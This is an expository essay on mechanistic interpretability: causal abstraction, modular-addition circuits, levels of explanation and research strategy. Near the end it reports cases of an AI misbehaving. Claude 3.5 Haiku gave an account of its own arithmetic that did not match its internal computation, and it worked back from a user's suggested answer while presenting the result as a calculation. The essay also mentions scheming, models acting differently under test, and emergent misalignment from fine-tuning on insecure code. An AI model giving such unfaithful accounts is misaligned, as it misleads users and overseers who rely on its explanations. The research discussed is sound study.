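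1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some set of activations that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

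In outline, the result follows from two facts. Every layer keeps the whole input, so someone with perfect knowledge of the network could work out from its activations what the algorithm would have computed by that point. Every output also has some set of activations that leads to it, so she could always find one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. A complicated enough translation can both work out the algorithm's state and find the activations.

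Sutter and colleagues regard the second and third assumptions as the strongest, and accept that at least one of them fails in some settings. They also prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) before training, if we ignore rounding.

The higher-level variable in such a match resembles "the switches were in a ringing position". We identify its values by working backwards from the outputs we need, so we should expect them to explain those outputs.

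### Finding algorithms in networks that have learned nothing

Proving that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for translations with a standard method, *distributed alignment search*. A program adjusts the translation in small steps until interchange interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of new interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

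They began with the equality task and a small three-layer network. When they allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tried matched the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which might suggest that the network does its comparisons early on. With non-linear maps, which can bend and stretch the space of activations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the evidence for early comparison disappeared. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, on a yes-or-no task where guessing would be right about half the time.

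Their other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. If an intervention changes this variable to ABAB, the answer should become "Kristi". The networks were language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights.

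Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, and matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most powerful map scored nearly 100% both before and after that point. The score therefore did not show whether the model had learned the task.

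These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that perform the task. The most likely explanation is that the map itself learned the task. The non-linear map is also a neural network, and the search trains it to produce the right outputs. An untrained model mixes up the information in a sentence but keeps most of it, so the map can use what remains.

Some matches failed. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and computes the answer from that copy. It scored around 50% with every kind of map, though further experiments suggest that a larger map would have done better. The maps also scored badly on names that appeared only in the test sentences.

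Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss anything the network stores in a non-linear way, but if we allow all maps, we can find whatever we look for. They know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Allowing only simple maps

The most popular remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps did better as the model itself improved, and were nearly perfect only once training was complete, as expected of a method that detects something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this reasoning appealing but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned some of the task themselves. They advise using linear maps when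 there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly.

Some evidence supports this for language models. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other things, and say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But nearly all of those studies looked only for linear variables. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use a non-linear scheme, in which the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the position.

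A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), argues that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no connections to anything later in the model. The model behaves exactly as before, yet a linear map can make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb.

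Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *g* be the idle neuron's value, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let *n* be the quantity that determines the verb. The model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. *n* is −0.5 in both "The man next to the counter", where *g* is −1, and "The woman next to the counter", where *g* is 1.

Now we describe the same state by *g* + *n* and *g* − *n*. For the man these are −1.5 and −0.5, and for the woman 0.5 and 1.5. In the sentence about the man, we replace *g* + *n* with the woman's value and leave *g* − *n* unchanged. Solving for the original quantities gives *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.5. Because *n* is now positive, the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The intervention has turned a difference in *g*, which does not affect the output, into a change in *n*, which does.

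Running the model without any intervention would reveal this error, since the model writes "the woman is" and not "the woman are". The error would be harder to catch if the idle neuron tracked something that usually goes with a plural subject. Sutter and colleagues call such variables parasite features, and found them in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition using trained linear maps. They conclude that a high score on interchange interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account.

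### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even without translations, too many accounts may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a unique explanation of a given behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and a model's assumptions determine it uniquely; Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations.

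To count explanations, the researchers needed networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Since both methods work, we can ask which one a network uses, and where.

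They searched in two ways. In the first search, they deleted parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the units that feed into it, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' inner variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

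As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation with the second method, and none did with the first. The counts are underestimates because the researchers left out the larger circuits. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

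Some of these explanations probably differ very little, for instance in whether they include a connection that hardly matters. The first method also shows only that a circuit's units can compute XOR on their own, after everything else has been deleted. It doesn't show that the intact network relied on them, just as Billy's readiness to throw a rock doesn't show that he broke the window.

The second method is harder to dismiss, because it intervenes on the intact network and still finds two different algorithms. But each match supports a set of true claims about what the output would be if we set certain units in certain ways, and those claims can all be true together. They conflict only if we also assume that the network uses a single algorithm in a single place, which interchange interventions don't establish. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)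 likewise allows several maps between the same detailed model and the same simple one.

Méloux and colleagues themselves doubt that we always need a unique explanation, since any account that lets us predict or control a network is enough for those purposes. If we do want a unique explanation, they don't think choosing the simplest account will give us one, because it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation for needing one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, for example that researchers should also have to justify what an account leaves out.

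### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could see the theorem as good news. They point out that a match always gives us a way to control the network in terms we understand, such as "same shape", and that on an interventionist view this is what a good explanation provides. But they concede that the required interventions may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out, and that many people will still deny that the network "really" implements the algorithm.

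They reply that we usually want an explanation to do more than summarize the cases we have tested. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when we replace the faces with up and down arrows, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, we were wrong about how general her method was. An account of a network should make the same sort of prediction, and a map contrived to fit one set of inputs usually won't.

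The experiment with names supports them, because the powerful maps that had "found" the algorithm failed when the names changed. Another 2025 study, by Huang and colleagues, is more encouraging. Using only linear maps, they located causal variables inside language models and used them to predict whether the models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped with these predictions in cases that could confuse other methods.

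This test is stricter when the new cases differ more from the old ones. For a map fitted to random shapes, a new set of random shapes is a much easier test than a set of arrows. In the equality experiments, the non-linear maps did well on inputs they hadn't seen, but those inputs were of the same kind as before.

We also can't use prediction to choose between the explanations of the XOR network, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every explanation that passed gives the right answer for all of them. Geiger and colleagues accept that if we care only about one precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to see what more we could ask for. To choose between these explanations, we would need to ask about something else, such as what happens when the network is damaged or learns another task. Predicting the effect of learning another task would also require knowing how the network learns.

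Training a network on more tasks seems to reduce the number of accounts that fit it. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute one or more logic gates at once. They found significantly fewer explanations as the number of gates rose from one to four, but no further significant change beyond four.

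## Networks that give the same answers by different internal routes

To add two numbers modulo *p*, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by *p*, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This task has *p*² possible inputs, usually a few thousand, which is far more than XOR has. Many different networks learn to do it without mistakes, and researchers have described some of them at every level from single weights to overall behaviour. If the networks work in different ways, they are a case of multiple realizability that we can check by examining their internals.

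### Turning numbers into angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and held back the rest. The network soon answered the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the held-back pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

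Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle. At frequency *k*, the angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, so counting from 0 up to *p* takes us round the circle *k* times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

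It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*.

Suppose *p* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *k* = 1. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1, and *w* is about 0.898 radians, or 51.4 degrees.

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

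The right answer scores well above the others here, but if *p* were 113, its two neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, since a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

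To test this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's computation (*ablation*) and measured how its error changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The last hidden layer has 512 neurons. Keeping only ten directions in the space of its activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, halved the error. Removing those ten directions made the network perform worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

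This is better evidence than the XOR circuits provided, because the researchers also removed the waves from the intact network and saw it fail.

They then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, its error stayed roughly flat on both the training pairs and the held-back pairs, while it came to rely less on memory and more on the waves. So the network gave the same answers to the training pairs by two routes at different times, and its answers did not reveal the change. The researchers could see the change only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of such measures, and Nanda and colleagues admitted that they could not predict when the sudden improvement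 would come.

### Multiplying the waves or averaging them

The trigonometric identity requires the network to multiply something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. A transformer can do this with its *attention* mechanism, which sets how much information to take from each position in the input. Those amounts also depend on the input, so the network in effect multiplies two quantities that both vary. To see what happens without input-dependent attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one transformer with normal attention and another with fixed attention, which always took the same amount from each number. Both learned to add modulo 59.

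Zhong and colleagues called the multiplying method the *clock* algorithm. They argued that the network with fixed attention used another method, which they called the *pizza* algorithm. It also starts by placing *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them, which has coordinates

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, and it fixes the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. The first factor depends only on the difference, and it fixes how far from the centre the midpoint is. The network still has to double the angle, but it can do so roughly without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for a network with ReLU units, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The score for each candidate is then approximately

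|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on *c*. The same candidate therefore wins, but by less when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If *a* − *b* = 0, the factor is 1. If *a* − *b* = −2, as with 3 + 5, it is |cos(−*w*)|, or about 0.62. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, four pairs whose answer is 1 come out as follows:

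| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza method would fail for numbers exactly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 12 is opposite 6 and 3 is opposite 9. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't tell them apart, although 12 + 6 should give 6 and 3 + 9 should give 12. An odd *p* has no exact opposites, and a second frequency can help with the pairs that the first handles badly. At *k* = 2, for example, the factor for 2 + 6 rises from 0.22 to 0.90.

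Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the representations of *a* and of *b*. A network that only averages the two should respond in the same way to both. The similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the normal one. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to its variation across all pairs. It should be low for a network that uses the pizza method, and it was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the normal one.

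They also cut the network with fixed attention down to a single circle, after which it got only 32.8% of pairs right overall and every pair wrong at certain distances. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With three circles it got 91.4% of pairs right, while the normal network, cut down in the same way, got all of them right.

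Further experiments varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks that kept little mostly appeared to use the pizza method, and networks that kept a lot mostly appeared to use the clock method, though wider networks needed more attention before the clock method took over. Some networks seemed to use one method for one frequency and the other method for another.

The networks varied beyond these two methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add. The pizza algorithm also has more than one version. The researchers define it by the pattern in the scores rather than by a particular circuit, and the circuits they found were more complicated than the one described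 above.

### One algorithm or two?

Some researchers hope that networks trained on similar data will arrive at similar mechanisms, so that studying one teaches us about many. The clock and pizza algorithms looked like a counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

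The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13, so the number is 8. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors the way 15 can, but a neuron that follows one frequency is active only for some inputs, so its activity roughly narrows down the answer. Neurons at other frequencies narrow it down differently, and together they single out one number.

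McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including transformers with normal attention, transformers with fixed attention, and simpler networks without attention. In every kind, the total input to most first-layer neurons was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency. In most of their training conditions, they could replace the neurons with such formulas and keep accuracy at 100%, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

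They also proved that if a network adding modulo 59 uses five frequencies chosen at random, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. For modulo 590, seven frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies needed should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and in their trained networks it did. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, all the kinds of network favoured frequencies that match those factors exactly, as we would expect if they were doing something like what the theorem describes.

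The abstract description is weak in that it rules out little. McCracken and colleagues remark that any wave would satisfy their theorem about which inputs activate a neuron, because they defined the relevant sets so broadly. A description that fits anything made of waves will fit both the clock and pizza algorithms, so we learn little from the fit. The results about the number of frequencies and the modulus of 66 are more informative, because the networks could have turned out differently.

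That paper still allowed that clock and pizza circuits could carry out the same plan in very different ways, so it did not deny multiple realizability. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and looked at the inputs to the first hidden layer for a single frequency. In both networks these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. The same was true across hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

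Their own figures support a milder conclusion. They compared two kinds of network using a statistic that is 0 when a measurement is distributed identically in both. The difference between networks with normal and fixed attention was about 0.03 for where neurons are most active, but 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which their table labels a very strong difference. They also found a few neurons in networks with normal attention that respond to the sum *a* + *b* directly, as the clock requires. The two kinds overlap, and neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity always separates them, so it seems best to treat "clock" and "pizza" as the ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the final scores and how those scores respond to changes, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the first hidden layer.

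I have found no sign that other researchers have settled the matter, one might say, since usage in 2026 is still mixed.

 

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as separate solutions and also credits the later work with unifying them.

The dispute resembles the one about the rewired ferrets. Clock-like and pizza-like networks give the same answers with different confidence, and their first hidden layers look much alike. The two sides disagree about how similar two mechanisms must be to count as one, although they agree on the value of every weight.

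The simpler networks in the same study differ more clearly. Those that receive the two numbers' representations already added together keep only the equivalent of the midpoint, in two dimensions, while those that receive them side by side keep both positions, in four. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two-dimensional version as a flattened form of the four-dimensional one, and so as part of the same family. But the networks hold different information at that stage and still give the same answers, so the case for multiple realizability doesn't depend on whether pure clocks exist.

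### What each description adds

The description "it adds modulo *p*" is true of every successful network, including those whose methods nobody has worked out and any that have memorised the whole table. From this description, we know we could swap one of these networks for another without changing any answers. A full account of one network's waves doesn't include this comparative information, because it doesn't cover networks without waves.

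The wave account covers fewer networks, but it explains why some frequencies matter and others don't. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which examined three transformers trained from different random starting points, notes that such models need not use the same frequencies, or the same number of them. Deleting frequency 14 might therefore destroy one network's accuracy and leave another's unchanged, though both had answered every question correctly. We could predict this difference from a list of each network's frequencies, but not from the fact that both networks add.

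Whether a network is more like a clock or a pizza affects its confidence. Suppose we multiply the scores in the example with *p* = 7 by 10 and convert them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The clock gives the right answer a probability of about 96% for every pair. The pizza gives it 96% for 4 + 4, 84% for 3 + 5 and only 49% for 2 + 6. Both networks answer every pair correctly, but the pizza is more likely to make a mistake on 2 + 6 if someone adds noise or removes one of its other circles.

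A more detailed behavioural account could include these differences, since anyone who records the probabilities can see them without looking inside the network. Zhong and colleagues calculate distance irrelevance from the scores alone. "It adds modulo *p*" therefore leaves out the difference because it is coarse, not because it describes behaviour. The internal account explains why confidence falls with distance and predicts which pairs the network will do worse on when a particular circle is removed.

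Once we know that the network adds correctly, whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm is irrelevant, in Woodward's terms, to its answer but still relevant to its confidence. An engineer who plans to compress the network should therefore consider which algorithm it uses, even though a teacher marking its answers can ignore this.

### From modular addition to large models

Modular addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 3,481 pairs modulo 59 and the right answer to each is known. Researchers can check a claim about what a network would do against every pair. Nobody can list all the texts that someone might give a language model, so two accounts of the model that agree on every text so far may disagree on the next.

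Researchers also knew roughly what to look for, because mathematicians have long used waves to describe numbers that go round in a circle. We have no comparable theory of which variables a network should use to judge which of two answers is better. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* presents an automated method that doesn't require guessing the mechanism beforehand. The method succeeds on modular addition, but this is an easy test because we can check the result against a known solution.

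Some of the findings extend beyond tiny transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in an image-generating network that learned the same task from pictures, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have seen them in large language models doing arithmetic. This suggests that networks commonly use waves to handle numbers. The results don't show whether a model's other abilities can be described as neatly, or how the many circuits in a large model affect one another. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to study a network with only one circuit.

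We also can't infer from small networks how varied the mechanisms in large ones are. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worried that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one simple task, a language model might contain many such circuits for each of its tasks. That might happen, but a large model trained on many tasks at once is under different pressures, and Méloux and colleagues found that training on more tasks reduced the number of explanations that fit. The evidence for a single shared algorithm is just as limited. McCracken and colleagues extend their conjecture only to other tasks with the same kind of algebraic structure, such as combining rearrangements of a list, and they have not yet tested most of those.

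## What this implies for interpreting neural networks

Researchers who study large language models have to work with partial descriptions, and they disagree about which ones are worth having. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the field studies the mechanisms behind networks' capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. A scientist may want a different description from someone who must soon decide whether a model is safe to release.

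### Three questions about one machine

The vision scientist David Marr thought that anyone trying to understand an information-processing machine should ask three questions about it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends these questions to researchers who study artificial networks, and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented network that judges answers.

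| Marr's level | Question | Cash register | Network that judges answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do, and why? | It adds prices | It picks the better answer |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, on what representation? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It estimates each answer's length and counts it in the answer's favour |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | Forty neurons in an early layer, and what they feed into |

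He and colleagues also applied the questions to deception. The top-level questions are what counts as lying for a language model and what purpose its deceptive answers serve. The middle-level questions are how the model represents the truth and how it combines that representation with whatever leads it to mislead. The bottom-level question is whether those representations sit in particular layers or spread through the whole network. They thought that most research up to then had concentrated on the bottom level and that the top level was underexplored.

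The table shows how ambiguous "higher-level explanation" can be. Read functionally, the colleague's sentence about length belongs in the middle row. The top row describes the network's job, and that description stays true even when the network does that job badly. A description at Marr's top level therefore differs from a summary of behaviour, although He and colleagues label that level "computation/behavior".

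Defenders of higher-level explanations claim that each level contributes something the others don't. One example is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but they could not work out from the map alone how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. This is good evidence about wiring diagrams, which describe a system only partially, but weaker evidence about artificial networks, because their weights and rules determine every output.

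Researchers can use what they know about a network at one level to constrain their explanation at another. Knowing the task narrows down the algorithms worth looking for, and knowing the machinery rules some of them out. For example, a researcher who knows that a network has fixed attention has reason to doubt that it adds by the clock method, even before examining its neurons.

### Is there one right way to divide up a network?

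Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation researchers look for. The explanation must be about the model itself rather than a larger product built around it. It must refer to things that actually exist in the network, trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. An explanation that only states what a part is for does not qualify.

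An explanation of a model can be faithful in two ways. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, if a child has memorised the multiplication table, explaining their answers as repeated addition is behaviourally faithful because it gives the same answers, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because the child recalls the answers rather than adding.

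Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be faithful to the network and also to compress it in a way that people can understand. Without the second requirement, a complete copy of the network would be the best explanation. They accept that how far to compress depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Guaranteeing the behavior of a safety-critical system takes more precision than slightly adjusting a chatbot's tone.

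They nevertheless think that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, which they call its *ur-explanation*. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Their evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large learned dictionary. The number of features depends on how researchers set up the autoencoder. One dictionary might contain a feature for punctuation, while another has separate features for commas and full stops. This *feature splitting* seems like a defect only if one expects a single correct dictionary. Williams and colleagues would choose between dictionaries by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

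Our purpose determines which effect we want to explain, but the network determines which distinctions matter to that effect. Suppose we want to know why a model starts the next word with a capital letter. Commas and full stops probably affect this differently, so a single punctuation feature would be too coarse. If we want to know why the model leaves a space, the difference between them probably doesn't matter. This is another example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance. The choice of explanation is therefore less subjective than "it depends on your goals" suggests, though several candidates may remain, as with the XOR network and its thousands of valid explanations.

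### Starting from the top or from the bottom

Other critics think looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach to such complicated systems. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up each neuron's contribution. They recommend that research on AI models likewise start from large-scale patterns.

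They also argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so explaining its behaviour in a paragraph would require astonishing compression. If such a paragraph existed, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against a short explanation of one behaviour. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a glider can be described briefly even if the rest of the grid is chaotic.

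They also argue that a simplified account leaves out rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where much of the danger lies. This is true of any coarse description, including the ones they prefer.

Their case against past results is more damaging. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some layers to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for a particular task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

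Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. In support, they note that models often behave much as before after losing entire layers. But those layers may still have contributed to the model's behaviour before they were removed.

The two camps also disagree less than their language suggests, because their dispute is about how finely to describe the network. A pattern spread across ten thousand neurons is still inside the network, and researchers test it by changing it and watching what happens. Williams and colleagues would call such a pattern a mechanism at a coarser level, since they don't reserve the word for any one level.

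### Useful results or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, presented the change that December in a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had earlier worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113.

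The team was disappointed with progress toward the larger goal, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they could rebuild a network's activations from a few features. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be, or what a given error implied about how well they understood the model. The team learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected a classifier built from sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

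It now recommends choosing a task that measures progress toward a real goal, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested, and trying the simplest methods first.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion piece by an OpenAI researcher, defends the older goal. One reason it gives is that behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, particularly if a model might be scheming. It compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead, while a proper debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

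Future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, which is another reason to understand why a safety method works. A method we understand is more likely to keep working, or we may at least see the failure coming. As a sign of progress, the researcher compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. A recent one needs about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuit comes from a model specially trained to have few connections, which makes the comparison less impressive.

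A commenter replied that full human understanding of a large model is unattainable. To be sure of the answer to even one question about the model, a person would have to show that no structure elsewhere in it overturns that answer, which requires examining the whole model in detail. The commenter saw little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches if we settle for an answer that is only well supported.

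Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about how science progresses. One argued that researchers will miss the most important discoveries if they have to explain in advance how their work will be useful, since Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics. Another thought that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

The pragmatic standard allows for understanding, since DeepMind's team accepts a task in which researchers make a risky prediction from a mechanistic account and check it. The ambitious side also can't promise that an account of a current model will fit a later one. The account helps with a new model only if we can tell which parts of the old mechanism the new model still has.

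### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

We can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which would be an easy way to get a higher-level explanation. Anthropic gave the limits of such conversations as a reason to look inside its models, and observed that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Its researchers then studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's earlier models.

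Researchers gave a language model the sum 36 + 59 and found features inside it working along two parallel routes. One route is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so together the routes give the right answer.

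When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But they found the same two routes, and no sign of carrying, in the version of the problem that came before this question.

The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and it learned to write similar ones. Learning to write them didn't require the explanations to match how the model adds.

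The case doesn't count against higher-level explanation in general, because only the familiar claim at the algorithmic level failed. "It adds" is true at Marr's computational level. The evidence also supports "It combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit", which is still a coarse description, since it leaves out nearly every number in the network.

A system's mistakes might also have shown whether it adds by carrying or by using a rough estimate. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, but can't make this mistake in 42 + 35, where there is nothing to carry. A system whose rough estimate is off could be wrong by ten in either sum. But a system that makes very few mistakes will provide little evidence for this comparison.

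A model's written working sometimes matches its internal computation. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it use the square root of 64. In another problem, it had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku could not compute the cosine. It wrote 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. A reader who saw only the written working for both problems would have had difficulty telling which calculation started from the user's answer.

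### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a particular kind of example. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then tested how general it is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

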